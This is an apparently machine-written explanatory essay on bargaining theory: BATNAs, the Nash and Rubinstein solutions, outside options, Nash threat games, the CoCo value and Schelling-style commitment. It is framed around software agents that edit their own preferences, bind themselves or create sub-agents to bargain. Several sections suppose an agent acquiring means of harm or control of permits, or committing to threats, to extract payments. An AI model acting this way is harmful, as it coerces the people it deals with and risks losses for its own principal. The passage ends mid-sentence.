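# Whether an agent can change its own BATNA by self-modification or by creating agents to bargain for it

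## Outside options, threats and bargaining power

A party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is the best course open to it if talks end without a deal. A seller with a second buyer waiting can turn down a poor offer, so a better BATNA usually brings a better price. People can improve theirs by, for example, finding another bidder before talks begin. An agent that can also rewrite its own preferences, bind itself in advance or create other agents to bargain for it has more ways to get a better price, but these may not all work by changing its BATNA.

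Suppose a software agent is selling a machine for its owner. The machine is worth 100 to the only serious buyer and nothing to the owner, and a scrap dealer will pay 20 for it. Before negotiating, the agent edits its own preferences so that it would rather scrap the machine than sell it for less than 70, and it shows the buyer the edit. If the buyer believes the edit is real, it does better to pay 70 and gain 30 than to walk away. But the dealer will still pay only 20. If the buyer values the machine at only 50, the agent will refuse any price the buyer could sensibly offer, and the owner will get 20 from the dealer when a sale at 35 or 40 would have been better for both the owner and the buyer.

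Researchers have begun to alter working agents in a related way. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines prompting and fine-tuning (further training) as ways to give a language-model agent an extra goal. This goal is meant to draw threats away from what the agent's principal, the party it bargains for, cares about.

### The fallback, its value and the lowest acceptable offer

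Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton introduced the acronym BATNA in their negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. The idea is older, and *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) connects it with what game theorists call the disagreement point or threat point, the pair of payoffs the two parties receive if bargaining fails. Theorists measure each side's gain from that point. In the machine case, the disagreement point is 20 for the seller and 0 for the buyer.

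A reservation point is the worst offer a bargainer will accept. The Harvard Program on Negotiation advises negotiators to list their alternatives, evaluate them, choose the best one (the BATNA), and use it to calculate the lowest-valued deal worth taking. If a seller's best alternative is a dealer's offer of 20, the seller's reservation point is 20, adjusted for the trouble of hauling the machine away.

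Negotiators who follow this advice properly keep their reservation point in line with their BATNA, which may be why people so often treat the two as the same thing. Formal definitions can encourage the habit. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks language-model negotiators, defines a party's BATNA as the highest value its utility function assigns to any outside option. This definition is harmless for an agent with fixed preferences, but if an agent can edit its utility function, an edit can change the value of the same visit to the same scrap dealer without changing how much money the owner would get. The table gives four versions of the machine case.

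| What changes before the talks | What a dealer really pays | Value the agent puts on selling to the dealer | Lowest price the agent accepts | Owner's receipts if the buyer's limit is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 | Between 20 and 50 |
| A second dealer bids 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The agent rewrites its preferences | 20 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| The agent binds itself to a minimum price | 20 | 20 | 70 | 20 |

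The last three rows can look the same to the buyer, because the agent turns down 69 in each. They differ in what the owner has left if the talks fail.

Real fallbacks are seldom as definite as a dealer's posted price. Sebenius objects to the common description of a BATNA as an outside option that does not depend on the other side. A longshoremen's union and the West Coast shippers it bargains with will almost certainly still be dealing with each other after any dispute, so each needs to consider what would happen after it said no. If delay strengthens one firm's finances and is quickly bankrupting the other, the first firm's BATNA may be to keep talking and refusing. Sebenius also notes that the best alternative to a deal with one party is often a deal with another party, on terms that are not yet settled. On this account, the least a party should accept is the expected value of what it would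 do after refusing.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The value of a better fallback depends on how the parties divide the gains from agreement. Under the standard rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, they pick the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It leaves no available gain unclaimed, treats parties in identical positions alike, does not depend on the units chosen for either side's utility, and gives the same answer if agreements the parties would not have picked become unavailable. Because of the condition on units, an agent gains nothing by modifying itself to multiply all its utilities by ten. To affect the outcome, a self-modification has to change how the agent ranks a deal against no deal.

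For a pie of 100 that both sides value in money, write d1 and d2 for the two fallbacks and x for party 1's share. The product to maximise is (x − d1)(100 − x − d2). It peaks where the two gains are equal, which gives party 1

x = d1 + (100 − d1 − d2)/2.

Each side first receives its fallback, and the two then split the remainder equally.

Suppose two parties divide 100 points so that each gets its fallback plus half the surplus. If both fallbacks are 0, each party gets 50. If party 1 raises its own fallback to 20, the surplus is 80, so party 1 gets 20 + 40 = 60 and party 2 gets 40. If party 1 instead lowers party 2's fallback to −20, the surplus is 120, so party 1 gets 0 + 60 = 60 and party 2 gets −20 + 60 = 40. The shares are the same in both cases because they depend only on the difference between the fallbacks, and each point of difference shifts half a point from one party to the other.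 Under this rule, party 1 therefore gains as much by lowering party 2's fallback as by raising its own by the same amount, even though lowering a fallback destroys value if talks fail and raising one creates it.

The source of the −20 also makes no difference to the formula's result. Party 1 gets the same 60 whether a drought would ruin party 2 without a deal or party 1 plans to do so itself. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an online essay on bargaining theory, objects to treating these cases alike, arguing that a willingness to pay a foe whom chance has locked into doing harm does not imply a willingness to pay one who had other options.

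### When an option to leave makes no difference

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model specifies the order of offers, which the Nash formula leaves out, and it leads to a different view of outside options. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Each refusal delays agreement by one round, and each round multiplies the value of what is left by a discount factor δ, which is slightly below 1 for patient players. Suppose both players have the same δ and the proposer's share is x. The responder can refuse and become the proposer one round later, which is worth δx today, so the proposer offers exactly δx. Then 1 − x = δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the proposer gets about 52.6 percent and the responder 47.4 percent. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches 50/50.

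If the responder can leave for an option worth 20, the proposer can ignore it. The responder would get 47.4 by refusing and making a counteroffer, so it would not carry out a threat to leave. If the option is worth 70, leaving is better than making a counteroffer, so the proposer must offer 70, but no more, to reach a deal. This is the outside option principle: with alternating offers and equal patience, an option to leave affects the split only if it is worth more than the share its holder would get anyway, and the holder then gets exactly the option's value.

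The two rules give very different prices. In the machine case, a seller with a fallback of 20 gets 60 under the Nash formula and 50 under the outside option principle. If a second dealer bids 70, the seller gets 85 under the Nash formula and 70 under the principle. An agent that rewrites its preferences to value scrapping at 70 gets those same prices, provided that the buyer believes the edit and values the machine at 100. An agent that only binds itself to a minimum price of 70 gets 70 under either rule, because the minimum rules out lower prices without changing the agent's disagreement point. Under the outside option principle, an edit that raised the value of scrapping from 20 to 45 would leave the price at 50.

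Which rule applies depends on how talks can end. They may fail in two ways. In a deadlock, the parties keep refusing each other's offers indefinitely; in a breakdown, someone leaves for good and both take their outside options. The breakdown payoffs belong in the Nash formula as d1 and d2 if each side makes one final demand and incompatible demands end the talks, or if an outside event may end the talks at any moment before anyone chooses to leave. But if either side can always make another offer, the deadlock payoffs belong in the formula, and outside options only rule out deals worse than leaving. In that case, being able to rent the machine out during the talks improves its owner's position in a way that a scrap dealer's offer of the same value does not. So an agent looking for leverage would need to know which kind of failure the other side is worried about before deciding what to change.

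The outside option principle holds most firmly when the option has a fixed value. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) examine what happens to it when the option is itself a negotiation. A seller can bargain with either of two buyers, one who values the good at h and one who values it at a lower amount, l. In each round the seller picks a buyer, and a coin toss decides whether the seller or that buyer names a price. If all three players ignore past refusals, the price approaches the larger of h/2 and l as they become more patient.

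For example, if h is 100 and δ is 0.9, a seller who deals only with the first buyer expects 50. If the seller turns to the second buyer, half the time it names the price and gets about l. The other half, it rejects the buyer's proposal and returns to the first buyer, where an expected 50 one round later is worth 45. Turning to the second buyer is therefore worthwhile only if the average of l and 45 exceeds 50, which requires l to be above 55. With greater patience, this threshold falls towards 50. A second buyer with an l of 20 is then useless to the seller, but one with an l of 70 raises the first buyer's price to 70, even though the seller almost never trades with the second.

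With buyers who value the good at 100 and 70, Abreu and Manea find equilibria at every price from 50 to 100 in the patient limit once players can react to history. The low prices arise when everyone expects the seller to go straight back to whichever buyer has just refused it, which removes the competition between them. The high prices arise when the first buyer expects a refusal to lead to long, fruitless talks between the seller and the second buyer. If chance decides whom the seller meets in each round, the seller gets at least 60, and the lowest equilibrium price they construct is about 67. They also give two conditions on behaviour that together restore the price of 70. The first is, roughly, that a buyer's relative chance of trading does not jump after it refuses a deal, and the second is that the seller never approaches a buyer hoping to fail. Both conditions are plausible enough,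 but a rival bidder is still a less dependable asset than a posted price of the same size, and most commercial BATNAs are rival bidders.

Force and litigation can also be outside options, and *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) adds them to Rubinstein's model. Either side can stop bargaining and try to impose a settlement, winning the whole pie with some probability and bearing a cost whether it wins or loses. Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it expects more from imposing a settlement than from the ordinary bargain. If the ordinary bargain is an even split of 100, a party with a 60 percent chance of winning and a cost of 15 expects only 45 from a fight, so the option to fight doesn't help it. With an 80 percent chance it expects 65, so its threat to fight is credible. Because fighting is costly, at most one side can be dissatisfied at a time, and if neither is, the option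 to fight has no effect on the bargain.

In Powell's model, though, each side knows only its own cost. The satisfied party in effect makes its best final offer, the dissatisfied party accepts it or fights, and sometimes the offer is too low. With risk-neutral parties, a stronger case for the plaintiff never lowers the chance of a trial and may raise it. A party that strengthens its outside option past the threshold therefore gets a better offer but also some added risk of no agreement.

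### Evidence from experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two rules in the laboratory. Economists had usually taken outside options as the disagreement payoffs and applied the Nash formula. The strategic prediction, that an option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would actually go elsewhere, did well compared with this conventional one. With the numbers from the machine example, such an experiment has to distinguish the strategic prediction of 50 from the conventional prediction of 60 when the option is worth 20, and 70 from 85 when it is worth 70.

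A later experiment by Kahn and Murnighan (1993), *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, outside options, the chance of termination and the order of moves in a single design. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the bargainers often wasted part of the gains. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between conditions when the theory predicted a larger difference.

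*Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak's review of alternating-offer experiments, includes a result that bears more directly on the outside option principle. Weg and Zwick had pairs of subjects divide $20, with one player paying $2.00 for every round of delay and the other $0.10. In theory the low-cost player takes nearly everything. Some pairs could also quit, which left both players with nothing and still liable for the costs they had run up. Nobody should quit on those terms, so the option should have changed nothing. But by the third game, among low-cost players who moved first, the top quarter of opening demands started at $18 without the quit option and at $14 with it. The low-cost player ended up with at least 80 percent of the money in 59 percent of such games without the option and in none with it. The high-cost players quit in only 4 games out of 108.

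So an exit worth nothing changed the bargain substantially, at least among people. Zwick and Mak suggest that bargainers exploit some advantages more readily than others, depending on where the advantage comes from, and experiments on patience fit this. In one, players divided 60 Israeli shekels, and theory predicted that the first mover would get 91 percent when more patient than the other player and 18 percent when less patient. The average final offers ran in the opposite order, and a model of equal payoffs fitted them well. When the experimenters replaced discounting with a fixed cost per round, the results strongly supported the theory's lopsided predictions. Binmore and colleagues had argued that people start from a familiar rule such as equal division and move towards strategic play as they learn the game. They may be right, but in that case both formulas are only rough guides to how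 people will use a new source of bargaining power, and they predict the direction of a change better than its size.

### Ways to shift a bargain

The most direct way to gain bargaining power is to change the fallback. Sebenius cites Steve Holtzman, chief business officer of Millennium Pharmaceuticals, who described calling six other companies as soon as a deal with one looked possible. Martin Lipton, a mergers lawyer, estimated that bringing in a competitor early was worth about 50 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent for better haggling at the end. A party can also try to weaken the other side's fallback, for instance by filing suit in a favourable court during the talks.

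An agent may instead bind itself to a demand. This changes the lowest offer it will accept but not its fallback, so the binding helps only if the other side learns of it in time and can afford to meet the demand. An agent that changes its own preferences needs no outside penalty to make it refuse an offer of 69, because it now prefers selling to the scrap dealer. But whoever cared about the money before the change bears the loss if no deal follows.

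Appointing a delegate can produce any of these effects. A principal may choose a negotiator with tougher preferences than its own, write a contract that pays the negotiator nothing for a sale below a certain price, or send someone who can call on other buyers. Adding parties to the talks is harder to classify. A newly created agent with its own money and its own use for the machine is a second bidder, so it improves the seller's fallback. If the seller funds that agent's bid, the buyer may see the same competition, but the seller has nobody to sell to if the buyer leaves.

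## Changing what happens if talks fail

An agent changes its BATNA most literally by changing what it can do without a deal. It can learn to do the other party's job, or build agents that do it. It can also acquire ways to make failure worse for the other side. Under the Nash formula, this raises the agent's payoff at the same rate as improving its own fallback. If talks fail, though, the agent may not want to carry out a threat to harm the other side, whereas it will want to use a better fallback.

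### Building a better fallback

Suppose an agent and a partner can complete a project worth 100 together, and neither can earn anything alone. They split the 100 equally. The agent then builds a second agent that does the partner's job badly, but well enough for the first agent to earn 40 without the partner. The first agent's fallback rises from 0 to 40, its share rises to 40 + 60/2 = 70, and the partner's share falls to 30. In general, raising an agent's fallback by x raises its share by x/2, as long as a deal is still worth more than the two fallbacks combined. The first agent would therefore spend up to 20 on building the second agent, even if it were certain never to use it.

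If the talks are sure to succeed, this spending is a pure loss to the two parties jointly, because the project is still worth 100 and the substitute goes unused. If the talks could fail, the substitute has some value as insurance. For example, if they fail 5 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, a substitute that earns 40 adds 2 to the parties' expected joint payoff. But the agent's own expected payoff rises by 21, because it also gets 20 more in the 95 percent of cases that end in a deal, which adds 19.

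The partner can do the same. Suppose each can build a substitute for the other at a cost of 15. If only the agent builds one, it gets 70 − 15 = 55 and the partner gets 30. If both build, their fallbacks are equal again and each gets 50 − 15 = 35. Each does better by building whatever the other does, since 55 is more than 50 and 35 is more than 30. But both would be better off if neither built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

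Economists have long studied a related problem called hold-up. A party that invests in making a deal more valuable has usually spent the money by the time it bargains, so the other party can claim part of the benefit. If V is the value of the deal, the Nash formula gives party 1 a payoff of (V + d1 − d2)/2, so an investment that adds v to the deal returns only v/2 to the investor. Suppose the agent has 15 to spend and can either improve the project by 26 or build the substitute. The improvement would make the parties 11 better off in total, but the agent would get back only 13 and lose 2. The substitute would make them 15 worse off in total, but the agent would get back 20 and gain 5, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff will build it.

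An investment that adds v to the deal and x to the investor's fallback gives the investor (v + x)/2. If v and x are equal, the investor receives what it adds to the deal, so it has the right incentive. A general skill, such as working faster on any project, may come close to this. The waste is greatest when v is zero, and an agent that wants only leverage has no reason to avoid investments that add nothing to the deal.

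These figures hold if the agent can use the substitute while the talks continue. In Powell's model, each side receives a flow of benefits during the talks. If payoffs are in money and both sides are very patient, each side's share is its flow plus half the gain from agreeing. If the agent can use the substitute only by leaving for good, the outside option principle applies. A substitute worth 40 then adds nothing to the agent's share, however much the agent spent on it, and one worth 70 adds 20.

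An outside option that is good enough to set the price can even reduce hold-up. In the machine case, a second dealer's bid of 70 fixes the price at 70 under the outside option principle. If the buyer then raises the machine's value to itself from 100 to 120, it still pays 70 and keeps the whole gain of 20. Under the Nash formula, the price would rise from 85 to 95 and the buyer would keep only 10 of the gain.

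The parties could also avoid the waste by making a deal before anyone builds. If only the agent can build a substitute, building gains it 5 after costs and takes 20 from the partner. The partner should be willing to pay, say, 10 for a promise not to build, which would leave the agent with 60 and the partner with 40. This works only if the partner can check and enforce the promise. Such deals also let an agent profit from merely being able to build a substitute cheaply.

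### Nash's model of threats

Nash's original bargaining problem takes the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats. Nash's 1950 RAND paper of the same title had already derived a solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain how the model works when the parties can pay each other money. Each party first declares a threat, which is the strategy it will follow if the talks fail and need not be harmful. The payoffs if both threats are carried out, (π1, π2), are the disagreement point. The parties then choose the actions that give the largest total payoff, s, and split the gain over the disagreement point equally. Party 1 therefore gets s/2 + (π1 − π2)/2, and party 2 gets s/2 − (π1 − π2)/2.

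Threats don't change the total s, so they can change only the difference π1 − π2. Party 1 wants this difference to be as large as possible and party 2 wants it to be as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. By John von Neumann's minmax theorem, there is a number δ such that party 1 can guarantee a difference of at least δ and party 2 can keep it to at most δ, possibly by using randomised strategies. The final payoffs are (s + δ)/2 and (s − δ)/2. If the parties cannot transfer money, they still choose threats before bargaining, but the choice of threats is no longer a contest over a single difference.

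In this contest, a party will accept a loss of 10 at the disagreement point if the other side loses 11, so it does not try to make its own fallback as good as possible.

Kohlberg and Neyman apply the model to two firms that plan to collude. Suppose the market price is 10 minus total output, and the firms' unit costs are 2 and 4. As monopolists, they would earn profits of 16 and 9 respectively. If they collude, the low-cost firm produces everything and they divide its profit of 16. The high-cost firm gets half its own monopoly profit, or 4.5, and the low-cost firm gets 11.5. The high-cost firm's best threat is to produce 3 units, although the price would fall to 3 and it would lose 1 on every unit. If the high-cost firm cut its unit cost to 3, its share would rise to about 6.1, even though the other firm would still produce everything.

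The model assumes that a firm has to carry out such a threat if the talks fail, though it is hard to see why it would choose to. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the economist John Harsanyi describes Nash's cooperative games as games where players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats.

### The CoCo value

Each player's payoff in Nash's threat model with money transfers is now called its CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) defines it by splitting a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. A player's CoCo value is the highest payoff in the cooperative part plus the amount the player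 can guarantee itself in the competitive part.

In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most together, $680, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport, which is an average of $340 each. In the competitive part, each seller's best choice is again the beach, where the first earns $200 more than the second, so half of that difference, $100, moves from the second seller to the first. This gives CoCo values of $440 and $240. To reach them, the first seller earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to the second, who earns $80 at the airport. The threats are harmless in this game because each seller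 would go to the beach anyway.

The next game has a harmful threat. Alice has no moves of her own, but she can pay Bob. Bob starts with the first two options in the table and later gets the third.

| Bob's option | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Bob's payoff minus Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore Alice | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Help Alice | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Harm Alice | −100 | 0 | 100 |

With only the first two options, the largest total is 90, and Bob's best threat is to ignore Alice, which puts him 40 ahead. His CoCo value is (90 + 40)/2 = 65 and Alice's is 25, so Bob helps and Alice pays him 35. This seems reasonable, since helping costs Bob 10 and brings Alice 60, and they share the gain of 50 equally.

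When Bob acquires the harmful option, the largest total is still 90, but he can now threaten an outcome that puts him 100 ahead. His CoCo value rises to (90 + 100)/2 = 95 and Alice's falls to −5. Bob still helps her, but she now pays him 65 for help that is worth 60 to her. Alice would be better off if they could not bargain, because Bob would then take his 40 and she would get 0.

Kalai and Kalai prove in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010) that a player's CoCo value is never less than its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. This does little to protect Alice, because the harmful option lowers her security level from 0 to −100. Kalai and Kalai also note that in some games a player's CoCo value is lower than its equilibrium payoff.

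Suppose Bob's best threat so far would leave Alice with a and Bob with b, and a new harmful option would leave her with a − h and him with b − c. Bob's lead over Alice grows from b − a to b − a + h − c. Since the largest total is the same, his payoff rises by half the change, (h − c)/2, and hers falls by the same amount. If c is larger than h, Bob ignores the new option. In the game above, h is 100 and c is 40, because Bob would have to give up the 40 he gets from ignoring Alice. The option therefore raises his payoff by 30, from 65 to 95.

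Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which the division depends on how much a threat would hurt the player making it. Player 1 would ordinarily get 1 and player 2 would get 5, but player 1 can choose an action that leaves both with nothing. Player 2 would lose five times as much as player 1, and the CoCo value gives them 3 each. If the same action would leave player 1 with −1, the division becomes 2.5 and 3.5. An older method due to Lloyd Shapley gives 3.5 and 2.5 in both versions, because it starts from the players' security levels, which don't change when the threat would hurt player 1 more. Shapley recognised the problem, and Kohlberg and Neyman prefer Harsanyi's later version, which agrees with the CoCo value when there are two players.

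### The return on means of harm

If people divide gains according to the CoCo value, an agent has a reason to collect weapons that it never intends to use. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives the example of an agent that can take an action it doesn't care about, but that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid. The agent can demand $500 for not taking it. The essay's main objection to the CoCo value is that it encourages everyone to invent nastier and nastier ways to hurt each other to strengthen their bargaining position.

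The rule also rewards the ability to help. In an example from Kalai and Kalai, one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $101. The CoCo value gives each of them $50, so the player who benefits pays the other $51. But an agent that learned to do 100 worth of damage would gain 50, the same as one that learned to provide 100 worth of benefit without losing anything itself. Since destroying something often takes less effort than producing it, an agent looking for the easiest way to gain may well choose damage.

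An agent can also do harm by refusing to cooperate. Kohlberg and Neyman consider an official who decides whether to license private projects and gains nothing from them. If he can approve as many projects as he likes, his position is worth half their total value, which Kohlberg and Neyman treat as a measure of the bribes he could collect. In another example, one firm develops a product and a second develops an add-on that is profitable only if both use the same technology. The first firm earns the same whichever technology it picks, so it can threaten to choose at random and cut the second firm's expected profit from 2 to 1. In the model, the first firm receives a payment of 0.5. An agent might gain similar leverage by taking control of a permit or technical standard that others need, and a principal might gain it by handing control of the fallback to a delegate.

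Alice has a reason to spend money too. If she bought a shield that cut the damage from 100 to 40, the harmful option would do no more damage to her than it cost Bob, and the payoffs would return to 25 and 65. She would pay up to 30 for the shield, and Bob would have paid up to 30 for the weapon. Together they could spend almost 60 and end up with the bargain they started with. The substitutes in the project example are just as wasteful when talks succeed, but they earn something when talks fail, whereas carrying out Bob's threat lowers the joint payoff from 40 to −100.

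### Whether the threatener would carry out the threat

If Alice refuses to pay and the talks end, Bob can choose between payoffs of 40, 30 and 0. His BATNA is still to ignore her and take 40, so acquiring the means to harm her has not improved it. The harmful option makes Alice's fallback worse only if Bob would use it. The CoCo calculation, however, uses a disagreement point that gives Bob 0.

If both of them think that Bob would carry out the threat with probability p and otherwise take his 40, the expected disagreement payoffs are −100p for Alice and 40 − 40p for Bob. An equal division of the gains then gives Bob 65 + 30p, so the threat adds nothing to his payoff if Alice does not believe it at all and adds 15 if she gives it an even chance.

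Bob could try to remove the doubt by binding himself. He would then get 95 if Alice gave in and 0 if she refused. If he could get 65 for certain without the threat, binding himself would raise his expected payoff only if Alice were less than about 32 percent likely to refuse. Extortion is therefore much more likely to be worthwhile against a victim who usually gives in than against one who usually refuses.

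Fewer threats of this kind count as rational in later game theory. In his contribution to Kuhn and colleagues, Harsanyi recalls that Reinhard Selten noticed that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, may include irrational strategies. Selten's first remedy was subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be the best available from every point in the game onwards, including points players do not expect to reach. Bob's plan to harm Alice fails this test if he chooses whether to harm her after she refuses.

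Kalai and Kalai's two procedures for reaching the CoCo value differ in when the players commit to their fallback actions. In the first, each player decides whether to join a binding agreement, and if either declines, they play the original game. In one equilibrium, both join because each plans to carry out its CoCo threat if the other declines. Bob would then have to give up 40 to hurt Alice after she had already declined. In the second procedure, each player fixes its fallback action when it announces whether it will join, so Bob cannot change his mind after seeing Alice's answer. But the equilibria of the original game are also equilibria of this procedure. If Alice expects Bob to decline and take his 40, she can decline too and get 0, which is better for her than −5.

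The essay on threat-dependent bargaining argues that a disagreement point should be taken seriously only if each side's fallback is its best response to the other's. This rule gives Alice 25 and Bob 65 whether or not Bob has the harmful option. The two colluding firms would fall back on ordinary competition, earning about 11.1 and 1.8, and the high-cost firm's share of the monopoly profit would drop from 4.5 to about 3.3. But many games have several pairs of fallbacks that meet this condition, and the essay offers no principled way to choose among them. The ROSE value is a later attempt to remove the reward for harm that doesn't hurt the side inflicting it.

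A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* defends the harsher disagreement point. Some decision theories tell an agent to choose a whole policy in advance and stick to it, and such an agent might carry out its threats because that policy helps it in bargaining. The objection has some force, but it makes the value of Bob's weapon depend on what kind of agent he is. The commenter also suggests basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. Parties that reach agreement never find out what would have happened if they hadn't, so they would have to look at cases in which talks did fail. If Bob had not harmed earlier victims who refused, his threat against Alice would count for little.

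### Chicken and the cost of extra options

Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. The essay proposes dropping one of them, which requires that giving a player an additional strategy never lowers that player's value. This axiom leads to Alice's payment. If Bob's only option without a deal were the harmful one, the disagreement point would actually be (−100, 0), and an equal division of the gains would give Bob 95. If he then regained the option of ignoring her, the axiom would require that he still receive at least 95, even though he would no longer have to harm her.

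The game of Chicken shows why the axiom can fail. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 0 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets −10 and the other gets 10. If neither swerves, they crash and get −100 each. Suppose the first driver's car was built without a steering wheel, and the second driver knows this. The second driver does best to swerve, so the first driver gets 10. If the first car has a steering wheel, the drivers are in identical positions. The second can hold out for the first to swerve, and a bargain that treats them alike gives each of them 0, so having the option to swerve leaves the first driver 10 worse off.

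The CoCo value is 0 for both drivers in both versions of the game, so it satisfies the axiom. The driver without a wheel gets nothing because the CoCo value allows the other driver to threaten a crash, which would leave both with −100 and neither ahead. But when one car cannot turn, the other driver does better by swerving than by crashing.

Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that the axiom fails in noncooperative games. They defend it as a principle for an arbiter, who would want to reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because knowing more options helps the arbiter find the largest total. This argument is good when the parties' options already exist and they only have to reveal them, but much weaker when the parties know the arbiter's rule in advance and can decide which options to acquire. Without an arbiter, a driver in a game of chicken may do better by removing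 the steering wheel in full view of the other driver.

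## Commitment to a demand

A bargainer can make itself unable to settle for less than it demands, much as a driver in a game of chicken can remove the steering wheel to make swerving impossible. Its BATNA stays the same, but the other side must then meet the demand or go without a deal.

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains the tactic with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. Before making an offer, the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now gain him $3,000 on the house but lose him $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather not buy. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet doesn't change what the buyer has if there is no sale.

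The forfeit has to exceed anything the buyer could gain by buying the house for more than $16,000. At a price just above $16,000 that gain is almost $4,000, so a forfeit of $5,000 is enough. With a forfeit of $3,000 he would still buy at any price up to $17,000, and the seller could hold out for that. Schelling also considers a buyer who likes the house because it is near his business. He could move the business, which would make the house worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. The bet doesn't reduce the house's value to him, and it costs him nothing if the seller gives in.

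### What makes a commitment hold

The seller has to learn of the bet and understand it, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The bet also has to be hard to undo. As Schelling points out, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party would get nothing from a sale at that price, so it should accept. The buyer could make a release harder to arrange by betting with many people at once, or with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

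Schelling imagines a society where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If two bargainers there know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it.

Real commitments are usually less definite. A union that wants a wage of $2 and expects an offer of $1.60 may persuade its members that the employer can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. The negotiators then risk losing their positions if they compromise. Similarly, the US government can hold firm in talks with other countries if a law fixes its position and Congress will clearly not meet in time to change it. The economist Abhinay Muthoo argues in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) that the tactic works best for negotiators who answer to a constituency. In his example, a minority government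 in a strong democracy should get a better deal than an unelected government, because backing down would hurt the minority government badly and the unelected one hardly at all.

An opponent can also try to talk a negotiator out of a commitment. If a union has promised its members a raise in line with "productivity", the employer may be able to show that the word has several meanings and that a smaller raise would satisfy one of them. This can also help the union if it has decided to accept less and needs an excuse.

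A commitment that holds can still fail because the demand is too high. In the machine case, the seller would get 60 under the Nash formula without binding itself. If it binds itself to 90 and the buyer gives in, it gains 30. If the buyer walks away, it gets 20 from the scrap dealer and loses 40. The commitment is therefore worth making only if the chance of failure is below 30/70, or about 43 percent. A better fallback reduces the loss from a failed commitment, but it also reduces the gain from a successful one. A seller with a second dealer's bid of 70 would get 85 without binding itself, so a commitment to 90 would gain it 5 if the buyer gave in and lose it 15 if the buyer walked away. The chance of failure would have to be below 25 percent.

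### Crawford's model of uncertain costs

Vincent Crawford built a formal model of Schelling's tactic in 1982. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta 2012) describes the model and later adapts it. Two parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each party decides whether to back down. A party that backs down incurs a penalty, which doesn't depend on how much it concedes. Neither party knows the penalties when it makes its demand, and each learns only its own before deciding whether to back down.

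A small example with these features shows how rational parties can end up with nothing. Suppose each party demands either 50 or 60 out of 100. Each then learns its own cost of backing down, which is zero with probability three quarters and 60 otherwise. If both back down, they meet halfway between their demands. A party with the high cost never backs down, because the cost would exceed its share. A party with no cost does better by backing down, because holding out would gain it only a little if the other party backed down and would leave it with nothing if the other held out. The table gives each party's average payoff.

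| Party's own demand | Average payoff if the other demands 50 | Average payoff if the other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 42.2 |
| 60 | 51.6 | 46.9 |

Each party does better by demanding 60 whatever the other demands, so both demand 60. Each then gets 46.9 on average, rather than the 50 it would get if both demanded 50, because one time in 16 both have the high cost, neither backs down and the talks fail. They can fail this way even though each party made the better choice given what it knew.

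### Muthoo's model and the cost of backing down

*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) changes two of these assumptions. Each party knows from the start what backing down would cost either of them, and a larger concession costs more. If the demands are incompatible, the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, calculated with these costs included. Under certain conditions on the costs, the model has a single equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with its marginal cost of backing down.

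Suppose party 1 demands z1 out of 100 points and loses a constant k1 for every point it gives up, while party 2 demands z2 and loses a constant k2 per point. Both fallbacks are 0. If party 1 gets a share x below z1, its payoff is x − k1(z1 − x). Moving one point from party 2 to party 1 then raises party 1's payoff by 1 + k1 and lowers party 2's by 1 + k2.

Now suppose the demands add up to exactly 100 and party 1 asks for slightly more. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two payoffs, so it favours party 1 if (1 + k1)/z1 is larger than (1 + k2)/z2. In that case party 1 gains by asking for more. If (1 + k2)/z2 is larger, party 2 gains by asking for more. The demands are stable only when the two ratios are equal, which gives party 1

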